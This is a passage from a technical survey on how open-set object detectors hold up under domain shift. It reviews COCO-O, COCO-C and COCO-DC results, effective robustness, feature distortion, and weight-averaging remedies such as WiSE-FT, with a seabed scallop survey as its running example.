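The soft prompt matches the best low-rank update with about 24,000 times fewer trained parameters. In the same comparison, DetPO scores 12.5, lower than the 15.3 that Gare and colleagues report for the same model without the extra confidence step. One reason is that the comparison covers all classes in a single query, whereas DetPO normally uses a separate query for each class.

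The tie at 14.2 is approximate because both scores come from single runs. Repeating the training with two more seeds on nine of the datasets produced a spread of 20% to 28%, or roughly 3 to 4 points on a dataset with a score of 14. Soft prompts varied more than low-rank updates. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* treats differences of less than about one point on a single dataset as ties, which seems too small a threshold given this spread. The average over 20 datasets should vary less, so the conclusion that the two methods perform about equally well overall is more secure than any result for one domain.

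The methods differ more clearly in how they affect the model's other abilities. Qwen3-VL's accuracy on NaturalBench, a test of questions about ordinary images, fell by 35% relative to its original level after the rank-64 update and by 56% after the rank-128 update. A soft prompt leaves the weights unchanged, so removing it restores the model's original accuracy.

The NaturalBench result is only indirect evidence about the second shift, because answering questions and drawing boxes are different tasks. Still, if ten images from the bay can damage a model's ability to answer questions about ordinary photographs, they might also damage its ability to detect scallops on the reef. The soft prompt may not prevent this, since it stays in place while the model detects scallops, and its vectors may have learned features of the bay's sand just as fine-tuned weights would. The direct test would be to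 adapt the soft-prompted and fine-tuned versions on one site and compare their mAP on another.

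## Tests of detectors on altered versions of familiar objects

Some tests keep COCO's 80 classes and change only the appearance of the images, whereas few-shot benchmarks change both. A detector that finds dogs in photographs has to find them in sketches, in fog or against an artificial background. The class names are ordinary English words, so an obscure name such as "holothurian" cannot explain a fall in mAP. The detector gets no examples of the new look, so for an open-set detector these tests measure what pretraining alone provides.

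### COCO-O, COCO-C and COCO-DC

For *COCO-O*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2023) searched the web for COCO's classes in six unusual forms. A query such as "cartoon dog" mostly returns pictures of one large dog in the centre, which is easy to locate, so they also searched for combinations such as "cartoon dog car". They limited the number of images per query to keep the classes balanced, and tried several search engines for rare combinations such as a bowl and a television in fog. The test set has 6,782 images and 26,624 labelled boxes. The last column of the table below gives the mAP of Faster R-CNN, a conventional detector trained on COCO, which scores 37.4 on ordinary COCO images.

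| Domain | Content | Images | Objects | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | photographs in rain, snow or fog | 961 | 4,509 | 25.1 |
| Painting | mostly watercolours | 954 | 4,879 | 23.3 |
| Handmake | origami, toys, sculptures | 961 | 3,266 | 16.3 |
| Cartoon | 2D and 3D animation | 1,996 | 8,774 | 13.9 |
| Tattoo | drawings on skin | 918 | 1,489 | 10.1 |
| Sketch | line drawings without colour or texture | 992 | 3,707 | 9.8 |

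Mao and colleagues ordered the domains by how much detail the objects keep, and the scores fall in the same order.

COCO-C consists of ordinary COCO images altered by computer with 15 types of corruption, grouped into noise, blur, weather and digital effects such as JPEG compression. Each type has five levels of severity, which makes 75 versions of the test set. Every corrupted image has a clean original with the same objects and boxes, so any fall in mAP comes from the corruption. COCO-O images have no such originals, so some of the fall may come from different scenes rather than a different style. Mao and colleagues checked one such difference, a slightly larger share of images with a single object, and found that it hardly affected the scores. However, the corruptions in COCO-C cannot change an object's shape or pose, as a cartoon does.

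COCO-DC keeps the object and changes the background in 1,127 COCO images where the object stands out clearly. Chhipa and colleagues describe four versions, in which the background has a new colour, has a new texture, is based on a machine-written caption, or is designed to mislead the detector. Of the three test sets, COCO-DC is closest to the survey team's problem of detecting the same scallop on a different seabed.

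### Effective robustness

A detector that scores higher on COCO usually scores higher on COCO-O too, simply because it is a better detector. Effective robustness (ER) subtracts this expected part. Mao and colleagues fitted a straight line to the scores of 11 classic detectors and found a slope of 0.45, so ten more points on COCO typically bring 4.5 more on COCO-O. Their formula has no constant term:

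ER = mAP on COCO-O − 0.45 × mAP on COCO.

Faster R-CNN averages 16.42 mAP over the six domains. The line predicts 0.45 × 37.4 = 16.83, so Faster R-CNN's ER is 16.42 − 16.83 = −0.41. It still lost 56% of its mAP, about as much as other detectors of its generation, so an ER close to zero does not mean that the shift did no harm.

If a detector keeps a share s of its COCO score, its ER equals mAP on COCO × (s − 0.45). Two detectors that both keep 60% can therefore have different ERs, such as 4.5 for a COCO score of 30 and 7.5 for a score of 50. The fitted line is also an extrapolation for the strongest models. Mao and colleagues apply the formula to COCO scores as high as 64.2, but no detector in the figure that shows the fit scores above 51.6.

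The table gives some of their results. "Extra data" means training data beyond COCO and the usual ImageNet photographs.

| Detector | Extra data | COCO | COCO-O | ER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 encoder | no | 37.4 | 16.4 | −0.4 |
| Faster R-CNN, PVTv2-B2 encoder | no | 45.6 | 24.9 | +4.3 |
| DETR, ResNet-50 encoder | no | 42.0 | 17.1 | −1.8 |
| ViTDet, huge | no | 58.7 | 34.3 | +7.9 |
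| GLIP, small | yes | 46.6 | 29.1 | +8.1 |
| GLIP, large | yes | 51.4 | 48.0 | +24.9 |
| EVA | yes | 64.2 | 57.8 | +28.9 |

### Backbones, detection transformers and pretraining in 2023

The backbone affected robustness more than the neck or head did. Replacing Faster R-CNN's ResNet-50, a convolutional network, with the transformer PVTv2-B2 raised its COCO-O score by 8.5 points. Mao and colleagues also tried other necks, which merge features from different scales, and other heads. None raised the ER above +0.6, and one neck lowered it to −2.0 even though it improved the COCO score. Longer training could also raise the COCO score without improving robustness.

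Transformers helped as image encoders but not as box predictors. DETR, which uses a transformer to predict the whole list of boxes directly, had a lower ER than Faster R-CNN with the same encoder. Mao and colleagues suspected that DETR depends too heavily on its training images because it learns from them where to look, but they did not establish the cause. The weakness may be limited to early designs. *LLMDet* (2025) lists DINO, a later detector in the DETR family (unrelated to the image model DINOv2), at 22.5 on COCO-O with a ResNet-50, which is an ER of +0.5.

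Pretraining had by far the largest effect. The best detector without extra data, ViTDet, had an ER of +7.9, compared with +24.9 for the large GLIP and +28.9 for EVA, a vision model with about a billion weights. These results also help separate the two causes of a fall in accuracy by showing that most of COCO-O is not hard in itself. Faster R-CNN scores 16.4 on images where the large GLIP scores 48.0, so much of Faster R-CNN's drop in accuracy must come from what it learned in training. But Mao and colleagues warn that the pretraining data for models like GLIP and EVA may have included similar images.

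More pretraining did not always help. Faster R-CNN had an ER of +1.2 when its encoder was pretrained on the larger version of ImageNet, but −1.9 when the encoder was pretrained with SwAV, a method that learns from unlabelled images. Repainting the training images in other artistic styles raised Faster R-CNN's COCO-O score from 16.4 to 20.4 but lowered its COCO score by 0.7 points.

### The 2024 zero-shot study

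Chhipa and colleagues tested three open-set detectors without adapting them. OWL-ViT's score fell from 26.4 on COCO to 16.0 on COCO-O, YOLO-World's from 39.3 to 23.4, and Grounding DINO's from 48.4 to 41.5. The detectors' ER values are +4.1, +5.7 and +19.7, respectively. Chhipa and colleagues conclude that Grounding DINO is the most robust of the three, but their other results make the size of its lead doubtful.

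| Test images | OWL-ViT | YOLO-World | Grounding DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 26.4 | 39.3 | 48.4 (from another paper) |
| COCO-O, average | 16.0 | 23.4 | 41.5 |
| COCO-O, weather | 19.5 | 37.9 | 33.7 |
| COCO-O, sketch | 14.6 | 15.0 | 44.9 |
| COCO-C, mildest brightening | 23.3 | 33.5 | 26.1 |
| COCO-DC, original background | 42.5 | 49.8 | 40.4 |
| COCO-DC, new colour | 33.4 | 29.3 | 44.4 |
| COCO-DC, new texture | 30.6 | 28.4 | 43.9 |
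| COCO-DC, misleading background | 22.8 | 24.6 | 34.7 |

The results for all three detectors share a problem. The prompt for each image listed only the classes that the image contains, which someone detecting species in reef photographs, for example, would not know in advance. If an image shows a tattoo of a dog and the prompt is only "dog", the detector can put the box in the wrong place but cannot call the dog a horse or a teddy bear. With all 80 class names in the prompt, it can, and each such mistake lowers the AP of another class. Miller and colleagues' test with absent classes suggests that such mistakes can be common.

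The short prompts also make the ER values hard to interpret. Mao and colleagues fitted the 0.45 line to conventional detectors, which choose among all 80 classes in every image. An open-set detector whose prompt lists only the correct classes has an advantage over them that is unrelated to robustness. This advantage may differ between the two test sets, so it may not cancel out.

A second problem affects only Grounding DINO. Chhipa and colleagues took its COCO score of 48.4 from the paper by Liu and colleagues instead of measuring it with their own prompts and settings. Mild brightening lowered OWL-ViT's COCO score by 12% and YOLO-World's by 15%. If it lowered Grounding DINO's by about as much, the model, which scored 26.1 on brightened images, would have scored about 30 on COCO in their set-up. Its 41.5 on COCO-O would then be more than ten points higher than its COCO score, which is hard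 to believe because COCO-O replaces photographs mostly with drawings, tattoos and handicrafts.

The COCO-DC results look odd in the same way. When the background changed colour, OWL-ViT and YOLO-World lost 9 and 20 points, while Grounding DINO gained four. The plain background did not help the other two, although it could help a detector by removing clutter. Grounding DINO also scored below YOLO-World on the weather photographs and below both of the others on the original COCO-DC images, although it is supposed to be the most accurate of the three on photographs. It did much better than both on sketches. Something in the set-up seems to have lowered its scores on photographs. A fixed confidence cut-off could do this by removing correct but low-confidence boxes, though that is only a guess.

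Separate measurements support this suspicion. *Vision-Language Model for Object Detection and Segmentation* (2025) reports that the small Grounding DINO scored 48.5 on clean COCO images and 32.3 on COCO-C, averaged over all 15 corruptions and five levels. Chhipa and colleagues' figures for Grounding DINO give a COCO-C average of only 18.5, even though their prompts were easier. Their YOLO-World average is 14.6, while the 2025 review reports 28.5 for the large YOLO-World and 27.4 for the medium one.

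YOLO-World's score on COCO-C also falls unevenly, by 7.2 points from the first level of fog to the second but only 1.1 from the second to the third. It shows a similar early drop under frost, brightness and most other corruptions, while OWL-ViT's score declines more evenly. Chhipa and colleagues may have used a different model size or resolution for the first level. Their finding that Grounding DINO declines more gradually than YOLO-World as corruption gets worse depends partly on this early drop.

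### What survives of the comparison

Grounding DINO is probably more robust than YOLO-World to a change of style, but by less than the 2024 study suggests. *LLMDet* reports 37.6 on COCO-O for Grounding DINO, with an ER of +15.8. *RT-DETR-World* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports 27.3 and +6.6 for the large version of YOLO-World. On these figures, Grounding DINO leads by about 10 points, compared with 18 in the 2024 study. The two scores come from different papers, so the prompts may still differ.

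The losses of OWL-ViT and YOLO-World also remain plausible, because nothing in the study suggests that their COCO scores came from another source. Each model's mAP was about 40% lower on COCO-O than on COCO, so YOLO-World has a higher ER because its COCO score is higher, not because its relative loss is smaller.

Their results on COCO-DC matter more for the survey team. The original and altered versions show the same objects, so any differences in the results must come from the background or from flaws left by the editing. With a new background texture, OWL-ViT scored 11.9 points lower and YOLO-World 21.4 points lower. Neither detector had been adapted to one particular background, as the team's detector would be after ten examples from a sandy bay.

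### COCO-O scores in 2025 and 2026

*LLMDet* and Zhang and colleagues' paper each introduce a detector and compare it with others on COCO-O. An asterisk marks detectors known to have trained on COCO images. This training raises a detector's COCO score, which lowers its ER for a given COCO-O score.

| Detector | Image encoder | COCO | COCO-O | ER | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | Swin-T | 48.4 | 37.6 | +15.8 | *LLMDet* |
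| DetCLIPv3 | Swin-T | 47.2 | 38.5 | +17.3 | *LLMDet* |
| MM-Grounding-DINO | Swin-T | 50.4 | 34.0 | +11.3 | *LLMDet* |
| LLMDet* | Swin-T | 55.6 | 36.1 | +11.1 | *LLMDet* |
| YOLO-World v2.1, large | YOLOv8-L | 46.0 | 27.3 | +6.6 | Zhang and colleagues |
| YOLOE, large | YOLOv8-L | 45.4 | 19.8 | −0.6 | Zhang and colleagues |
| OV-DEIM, large | ViT-S | 45.9 | 43.3 | +22.7 | Zhang and colleagues |
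| RT-DETR-World, base* | DINOv3, base | 47.2 | 46.2 | +24.9 | Zhang and colleagues |

RT-DETR-World, a fast detector from October 2026 that keeps its web-scale image encoder, DINOv3, frozen, scores only one point lower on COCO-O than on COCO. Its COCO-O score of 46.2 is still below those of two 2023 models, the large GLIP (48.0) and EVA (57.8), so recent progress has mainly been in making small models similarly robust. Zhang and colleagues' COCO-O table covers only fast detectors and omits larger recent models such as SAM 3.

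Accepting text prompts does not make a detector robust. YOLOE is an open-set detector, but it falls almost exactly on the line for conventional detectors from before 2023. YOLOE and OV-DEIM use the same text encoder and detection data, and their COCO scores are within half a point of each other. However, OV-DEIM scores 23.5 points higher on COCO-O. The difference must come from the image encoder, including its training before detection, or from the detector's design. This agrees with the 2023 finding on backbones.

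The encoder does not explain all of the variation, though. The first four detectors in the table all use Swin-T, as does the small GLIP, which scores only 29. Differences in pretraining data probably explain much of the spread. The LLMDet detector is MM-Grounding-DINO after further training on about a million images with detailed captions, including COCO images. This training raised its COCO score by 5.2 points but its COCO-O score by only 2.1. *LLMDet* presents the COCO-O gain as greater robustness to domain shift, but the gain is slightly smaller than the 0.45 line predicts from the improvement on COCO.

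### Corruption and bad weather

Pretraining data seem to help much less when the image loses information. In *Robust Onion*, Pathak, Karuppasamy and colleagues (2026) tested six families of open-set detectors on images with pixelation, motion blur and simulated air turbulence. They pixelated each image by shrinking it by a factor of 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 and enlarging it again. Across models, the share of mAP that a detector kept on COCO had a correlation of 0.68 to 0.78 with model size, but only 0.35 to 0.42 with the size of the pretraining set.

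Pathak and colleagues compared four versions of the small MM-Grounding-DINO, trained on different combinations of datasets, and all four kept 58% to 61% of their mAP under pixelation. They also compared versions of GLEE that were trained the same way but had different backbones. GLEE kept 50% of its mAP with a convolutional network and 84% with its largest transformer. They conclude that the backbone determines robustness and that pretraining contributes little.

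That conclusion holds for blurred and pixelated images but not for COCO-O. A model can learn what a sketched dog looks like from the many sketches on the web, but web data cannot restore the detail that pixelation removes. Pathak and colleagues also attribute Grounding DINO's lead in the 2024 study to its higher accuracy on clean images. OV-DEIM and YOLOE are a counterexample, since they have nearly the same clean accuracy but very different COCO-O scores.

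Pathak and colleagues used a language model to rewrite the captions used as prompts so that they mentioned the low resolution, but this changed accuracy too little to justify the effort. The number and size of objects mattered more. Detectors kept about 60% of their accuracy on ODinW-13, nearly twice the share they kept on COCO at the same level of pixelation. About half of ODinW-13's images contain a single object, compared with 12% of COCO's, and ODinW-13 has far fewer very small objects. A seabed with many small scallops is more like COCO, so accuracy losses there should be larger than on ODinW-13.

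Gains from training on clean images sometimes carried over well to altered ones. Fine-tuning on COCO raised the score of FIBER, an open-set detector with a transformer backbone, by 8.9 points on clean images and 5.8 on pixelated ones, which left its pixelated score at about the same share of its clean score as before. These runs used the full COCO training set, so they are weak evidence about fine-tuning on ten examples.

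Driving scenes better represent natural conditions. The 2025 review tested detectors zero-shot on street images sorted by weather, scoring boxes at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

| Detector | Clear day | Clear night | Foggy day | Rainy dusk | Rainy night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO, small | 38.9 | 29.7 | 30.2 | 27.8 | 13.8 |
| YOLO-World, large | 36.3 | 30.1 | 29.2 | 25.8 | 13.6 |
| GLIP, small | 34.4 | 15.1 | 27.2 | 24.0 | 11.1 |

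All three detectors lose nearly two thirds of their accuracy between a clear day and a rainy night, and Grounding DINO's advantage over YOLO-World almost disappears. The images come from several datasets, and some of the rain and fog is artificial, so weather alone does not explain the losses. The results still show that "weather", the easiest domain of COCO-O, can include conditions in which these detectors find few objects.

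### Changed surroundings

COCO-O cannot show how far a detector relies on an object's surroundings, because a cartoon changes both the object and the background. *ContextShift* (2026) tests this by changing objects' surroundings in a controlled way. It compares detectors whose mAP falls by almost the same proportion from COCO to COCO-O, between 49.6% and 50.8%. When the surroundings change, the number of objects missed per image rises by 23.5% to 71.8%, depending on the detector. A survey team choosing among these detectors by their COCO-O scores would see almost no difference, although one might miss far more scallops than another when the seabed changes.

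Training can reduce a detector's dependence on the background. *Consistency Beyond Contrast* (2026) generates new backgrounds for training images and trains an open-set detector to respond to an object the same way against each background. The resulting detectors lost little accuracy on test images with new backgrounds, but they lost about the same proportion of accuracy as the original detectors under noise and changes of contrast, saturation or lighting.

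## Experiments that train on few examples and test in another domain

A pretrained detector that works well in new domains may work less well in them after it is adapted to one domain. Testing this requires adapting a model with examples from one domain and evaluating it in another. Most researchers who have done so used image classifiers, which assign one label to a whole image. They found that fine-tuning can raise accuracy in the training domain while lowering it in the test domain.

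### Feature distortion and forgetting

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar et al., 2022) compared full fine-tuning with linear probing, which freezes the encoder and trains only the last layer (the head). Averaged over ten dataset shifts, full fine-tuning had higher accuracy on new images from the training domain (85% versus 83%), but linear probing had higher accuracy in the shifted domain (66% versus 59%).

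Kumar and colleagues base their explanation on a model that computes v·B·x, where x is the input, B the pretrained encoder and v the head. Gradient descent changes B only along directions that occur in the training inputs, but the head, which applies to every input, adjusts to the altered features. They call this feature distortion.

For example, suppose x₁ is the strength of a scallop's outline against sand, x₂ is its strength against rock, and the correct output is 2x₁ + 2x₂. Pretraining has produced B = (1, 1), and the head starts at v = 1. The labelled examples all come from sand, so x₂ is 0 in every one of them.

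- Linear probing raises v to 2. The model then computes 2x₁ + 2x₂, which is correct everywhere.
- Full fine-tuning raises v and the first entry of B together until their product is 2, so each ends at 1.41. The second entry of B is still 1. The model computes 2x₁ + 1.41x₂, which is perfect on sand and 29% too low on rock.

Stopping the training early does not help. In the example, the factor for rock climbs from 1 to 1.41 and never gets near 2. Kumar and colleagues prove a similar result for two-layer linear networks.

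It helps to run linear probing first and then full fine-tuning, a sequence known as LP-FT. In the example, linear probing already fits the data, so fine-tuning has nothing left to change. On the ten shifts, LP-FT scored about ten points higher than plain fine-tuning in the new domain and one point higher in the old one. It also changed the encoder's features 10 to 100 times less.

These results depend on good pretrained features and a large shift. Full fine-tuning could beat linear probing when the encoder was weaker or when the new test set closely resembled the old one.

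In an open-set detector, the text vector for a class name replaces the classification head. If the detector already responds well to "scallop", training on ten labelled scallops should need to correct little and so cause little distortion. A name such as "holothurian" is a worse starting point, so training has more to change. This is a prediction, because Kumar and colleagues did not test detectors.

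A distorted model can still be better than it was before training. In the example, the output for rock improves from 1 to 1.41, though it could have improved more. Forgetting, in which the model loses an ability it had before, is more serious. For example, Qwen3-VL lost 35% of its accuracy on questions about ordinary images after the rank-64 update, which used only ten examples per class.

### Averaging the original and tuned weights

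CLIP also performs worse on shifted data after fine-tuning than before. In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) trained a large CLIP model on ImageNet and tested it on five shifted versions of that dataset, including sketches, artworks and objects in unusual scenes.

| Version of CLIP | ImageNet | Average of five shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Original, class names only | 76.6 | 73.4 |
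| Last layer tuned | 85.2 | 72.6 |
| All layers tuned | 86.2 | 68.6 |
| Average of the original and the fully tuned weights | 86.8 | 76.9 |

The last row is their remedy, WiSE-FT. It computes

θ = (1 − α) θ₀ + α θ₁,

where θ₀ contains the original weights, θ₁ the tuned ones, and α is a number between 0 and 1. The table uses α = 0.5, which Wortsman and colleagues recommend when nothing is known about the new domain. The result is a single model, so it costs no more to run than either parent.

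If only the last layer has changed, averaging the weights is the same as averaging the two models' scores. In an invented example, the tuned model gives a scallop in the bay 8 for "scallop" and 2 for "stone", while the original model gives it 4 and 5. The averages are 6 and 3.5, so the averaged model chooses "scallop", as the tuned model did. For a scallop on the reef, the tuned model gives 4 and 5 and the original gives 7 and 3. The averages are 5.5 and 4, so the averaged model again chooses "scallop", this time as the original did. Averaging works if each model is more confident than the other where it is more accurate, and Wortsman and colleagues found that this was generally true.

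The reason is less clear when all layers have changed. Averaging two networks that started from different random weights produces a network that performs no better than chance. But a tuned model starts from the original model's weights, and accuracy stays high along the straight line between the two sets of weights. Wortsman and colleagues observed this on ImageNet and all five shifts but left the explanation open.

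They also found that accuracy in the old domain can be a poor guide for choosing training settings. Learning rates of 0.00003 and 0.000003 gave ImageNet scores only 0.3 points apart, but accuracy under shift differed by as much as 8 points. A survey team that compares two training runs on bay images could therefore choose the one that does much worse on the reef. Averaging reduced this sensitivity to the learning rate.

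### The low-shot study and its datasets

Wortsman and colleagues got their main results using all of ImageNet, which has more than a million labelled images. In *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Singh, Sarangmath and colleagues (2023) asked whether such remedies still work with much less data. They trained classifiers on small subsets of three datasets and tested them on images from other sources.

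| Dataset | Task | Training images | Test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1,000 classes, mostly everyday objects | about 1,000, 5,000 or 13,000 | the five shifts above |
| iWildCam | 182 animal species | 1,370, 12,973 or 25,931 | other camera traps |
| Camelyon | tumour or no tumour in small tissue images | 3,000, 15,000 or 30,000 | other hospitals |

"Low-shot" here means thousands of images, whereas a 10-shot task with three classes has 30 labelled boxes. The counts per class are closer, since the smallest ImageNet subset has one image per class and the smallest iWildCam subset averages between seven and eight per species, though very unevenly. But all classes share the encoder, so a thousand images give it far more varied training than 30 boxes.

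Singh and colleagues chose their training settings using only images from the training domain. This matches the survey team's situation better than competitions where entrants could see their test scores do.

Singh and colleagues tested LP-FT, WiSE-FT, Model Soups and RobustViT. Model Soups averages the weights of several models fine-tuned with different settings. They added each of nine candidates to the average only if it improved accuracy in the training domain. RobustViT finds the main object in each image without using labels, then trains the classifier so that the parts of the image that most affect its output match that object. This directly targets the classifier's dependence on the background, but it requires images with a distinct main object, so they used it only on ImageNet.

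### Relative robustness

Effective robustness, the accuracy under shift beyond what accuracy in the training domain predicts, can be misleading for a model that is poor everywhere. Singh and colleagues therefore report it together with relative robustness. If a remedy r gives accuracy A_new(r) in the new domain and A_old(r) in the old one, the two measures are

effective: ρ = A_new(r) − β(A_old(r))

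relative: τ = A_new(r) − A_new(s).

Here s is a standard model trained on the same amount of data without the remedy, and β is a curve fitted to the results of many standard models. The curve is β(x) = σ(w·logit(x) + b), where logit(x) = ln(x/(1 − x)) and σ is its inverse.

With class names and no training, CLIP scores 9.7% on iWildCam images from the familiar cameras and 16.8% on those from new ones. With the fitted values w = 0.850 and b = −0.496, the curve predicts 8.4% for the new cameras, so ρ is +8.5. CLIP looks very robust by this measure, but a standard model trained on all the data scores 40.0% on the new cameras, so τ is −23.2.

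Relative robustness alone has the opposite weakness, because any change that makes a model better overall will raise it. With about 26,000 iWildCam images, LP-FT improved accuracy on new cameras by 6.2 points, but its ρ was −1.0, meaning the gain was no larger than expected from the model's better accuracy on the old cameras. Singh and colleagues say that a remedy improves robustness only if both relative robustness and ρ are positive.

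On Camelyon they give more weight to τ, because the curve explains only half the variation among standard models there, so accuracy at the training hospitals is a poor predictor of accuracy at other hospitals.

Without training on labelled examples from either group of cameras, CLIP scored seven points higher on the new cameras than on the old ones. The two test sets must therefore differ in difficulty or in their mix of species, so the change in a model's score between them does not measure how much performance it loses by moving to new cameras.

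### Which starting model was most robust

Singh and colleagues first froze each encoder and trained only a classifier on top. The table gives accuracy in the new domain, averaged over the three subset sizes, for encoders of the same general design. MSN and DINO are encoders pretrained on ImageNet images without labels. (This DINO is the predecessor of DINOv2, not the detector of the same name.)

| Starting model | ImageNet shifts | iWildCam | Camelyon |
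|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, class names only | 57.4 | 16.8 | 51.6 |
| CLIP, trained classifier | 27.5 | 19.1 | 77.3 |
| MSN | 22.8 | 19.7 | 78.8 |
| DINO | 22.0 | 19.8 | 84.3 |
| Supervised on ImageNet | not tested | 18.6 | 83.2 |

No starting model was best on every dataset. CLIP with class names was far ahead on ImageNet but close to chance on Camelyon, which has only two classes. DINO beat CLIP by seven points on Camelyon but by only 0.7 points on iWildCam, a gap that hardly supports Singh and colleagues' description of DINO as much better there.

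The ranking also applies only to frozen encoders. After fine-tuning, CLIP outperformed the frozen DINO on both datasets. Web-scale pretraining may therefore provide useful information about animals and tissue that a classifier on top of a frozen encoder cannot use.

On ImageNet, adapted models were more accurate under shift when they started from CLIP's text-based head, which is built from the class names. LP-FT replaced this head with a newly trained one, and with one labelled image per class its accuracy under shift was 23.2%, compared with 57.4% for CLIP without fine-tuning. With 13 images per class it reached only 44.7%. WiSE-FT started from the text-based head and reached 57.9% to 58.4%, so a few thousand labelled photographs of common objects improved accuracy in the new domain by at most one percentage point.

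### Which remedies worked with little data

The next table gives accuracy in the new domain at each amount of data. The figures for DINO with LP-FT are the published relative robustness plus the reference model's accuracy. The scores for the other remedies are averages of two runs.

| Model | iWildCam: 1,370 / 12,973 / 25,931 / all | Camelyon: 3,000 / 15,000 / 30,000 / all |
|---|---|---|
| DINO, reference | 13.8 / 21.9 / 23.8 / 43.0 | 86.4 / 83.9 / 82.7 / 81.8 |
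| DINO with LP-FT | 18.4 / 27.1 / 30.2 / 42.7 | 85.4 / 79.5 / 80.2 / 90.4 |
| CLIP with LP-FT | 19.9 / 23.9 / 29.8 / 33.9 | 80.8 / 76.8 / 71.0 / 87.7 |
| CLIP with Model Soups | 16.8 / 22.7 / 25.1 / 35.1 | 76.2 / 78.7 / 81.0 / 89.6 |
| CLIP with WiSE-FT | 22.9 / 31.6 / 35.4 / 44.9 | 88.9 / 86.8 / 87.8 / 94.4 |

On Camelyon, LP-FT raised DINO's accuracy by 8.6 points with all the data but lowered it by 1.0 to 4.4 points with the smaller subsets. On iWildCam, LP-FT helped DINO with little data but made almost no difference with all of it.

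This reversal from helpful to harmful comes partly from a change in the reference model. With the small subsets, Singh and colleagues compared each remedy with a model that had a frozen encoder and a trained classifier. With all the data from iWildCam or Camelyon, they compared it with a fully fine-tuned model. The Camelyon results still show that freezing DINO was the better choice with up to 30,000 images.

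On Camelyon, when the training set grew from 3,000 to 30,000 images, the accuracy of CLIP with LP-FT fell from 80.8% to 71.0% in unfamiliar hospitals and from 87.6% to 76.1% in familiar ones. More data from the same source should not lower accuracy in the familiar hospitals, so the loss probably comes from a problem in training rather than a failure to transfer.

WiSE-FT with CLIP was the only remedy that significantly improved robustness on all three datasets and at most data sizes. On Camelyon, however, Singh and colleagues set α = 1, which keeps only the tuned weights, because this gave the best accuracy in the familiar hospitals. Averaging the tuned weights equally with those of the original model, which cannot do the task, gave 60.0% accuracy in the new hospitals across the small subsets, compared with 87.7% for the tuned weights alone.

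The success on Camelyon therefore came from ordinary fine-tuning that started from a head based on class names. This result seems to conflict with the theory of feature distortion. That head was little better than chance, so under the theory, fine-tuning from it should have distorted the encoder more than LP-FT did, yet it scored 8 to 17 points higher. However, LP-FT may have had a training problem, so it is hard to say whether the theory fails here.

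On ImageNet, all four remedies helped MSN when data were scarce. RobustViT gave the most consistent gains under shift, 5.3 to 5.7 points, compared with 1.1 points with the full training set. This is encouraging for the survey team because their labelled boxes already separate each scallop from the seabed. But Singh and colleagues did not test whether RobustViT helps when the same kind of object appears at a new site.

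Results could also vary widely between runs. Two runs of CLIP with LP-FT on 3,000 Camelyon images differed by about 1.3 points on hospitals seen in training and 13 points on new ones. The usual validation score would not have shown which model was better.

### Weight averaging in detectors

Wortsman and colleagues left object detection to future work. In *WiSE-OD*, Medeiros, Belal and colleagues (2025) applied Wortsman's method to three conventional detectors trained on COCO's colour photographs. They fine-tuned each detector on infrared images, then tested it on infrared images with added noise, blur, weather effects and other corruptions. Each detector therefore faces a shift from colour to infrared during adaptation and a shift from clean to corrupted images at test time.

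The table shows Faster R-CNN's results on LLVIP, a surveillance dataset with boxes around pedestrians. Scores are mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5, and the corruptions are at their highest severity.

| Version | Clean infrared | Average of 14 corruptions | Snow | Changed contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully fine-tuned | 93.7 | 56.4 | 13.5 | 0.0 |
| Heads only | 91.8 | 71.0 | 69.9 | 51.5 |
| Heads first, then everything (LP-FT) | 92.2 | 70.0 | 69.3 | 48.9 |
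| Average of COCO and fully tuned weights | 96.1 | 75.1 | 66.0 | 10.6 |

Full fine-tuning scored 1.9 points higher than head tuning on clean images but 14.6 points lower on corrupted ones, the same pattern as in classification. Fine-tuning on clean infrared images reduced the detector's score from 33.7 to 13.5 in snow and from 47.5 to 0.0 with changed contrast, so it lost abilities it had before any infrared training. LP-FT avoided most of this loss. It did not beat head tuning on corrupted images, though it had beaten linear probing in Kumar and colleagues' experiments.

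Averaging gave the best result both overall and on clean images. On images with changed contrast, however, the averaged detector scored 10.6, far below both the original detector and the one with only its heads tuned. Equal averaging is therefore a reasonable default, but it can still perform poorly under a particular condition.

This is good evidence about the order of events but weak evidence about ten-shot adaptation, because Medeiros and colleagues trained on about 9,600 LLVIP images and their detectors cannot accept new class names. Adding computer-generated snow to images of the same streets is also a different kind of change from moving a camera to a new place.

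For open-set detectors, *Scaling Open-Vocabulary Object Detection* (2023) reports a similar trade-off. Its detector, OWLv2, the successor to OWL-ViT, is first trained on boxes drawn by another detector. Fine-tuning on the common classes of LVIS then improves accuracy on similar data but reduces robustness on other data. The version with the best results on ODinW-13 combined the two models, with a weight of 0.4 on the fine-tuned model and 0.6 on the earlier one. Here too the fine-tuning set was large, so the best weight after training on 30 boxes could be quite different.

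Neither detection study adapts an open-set model with a few examples from one place and tests it in another. A direct experiment would adapt Grounding DINO with ten scallops from the bay, then compare it on the reef with the same detector without adaptation. The adapted detector shows relative robustness only if the bay examples improve its performance on the reef, meaning that its mAP there, m(bay→reef), is higher than the zero-shot mAP, m₀(reef).

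The earlier invented figures show why this comparison matters. Adaptation with bay examples gave 20 mAP in the bay and 12 on the reef. Suppose the unadapted detector scores 8 in the bay and 13 on the reef. Adaptation then adds 12 points in the bay and loses 1 on the reef, but the K-shot protocol would measure only the gain.

Repeating the test with averaged weights, heads alone and a soft prompt would show which form of adaptation loses least. This comparison would need several draws of the ten scallops, because scores vary so much between draws. The experimenter would also have to fix α and the training settings before looking at the reef scores, since the survey team will have no labelled reef images for choosing them.

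### LAB-Det and domain generalisation

Domain generalisation usually means training a model for domains whose images are unavailable during training. *LAB-Det* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for a detector that gets one labelled example per class from the target domain and no further training. The examples and test images come from the same dataset, either UODD or NEU-DET, so the experiments test the first shift, as the K-shot benchmarks do.

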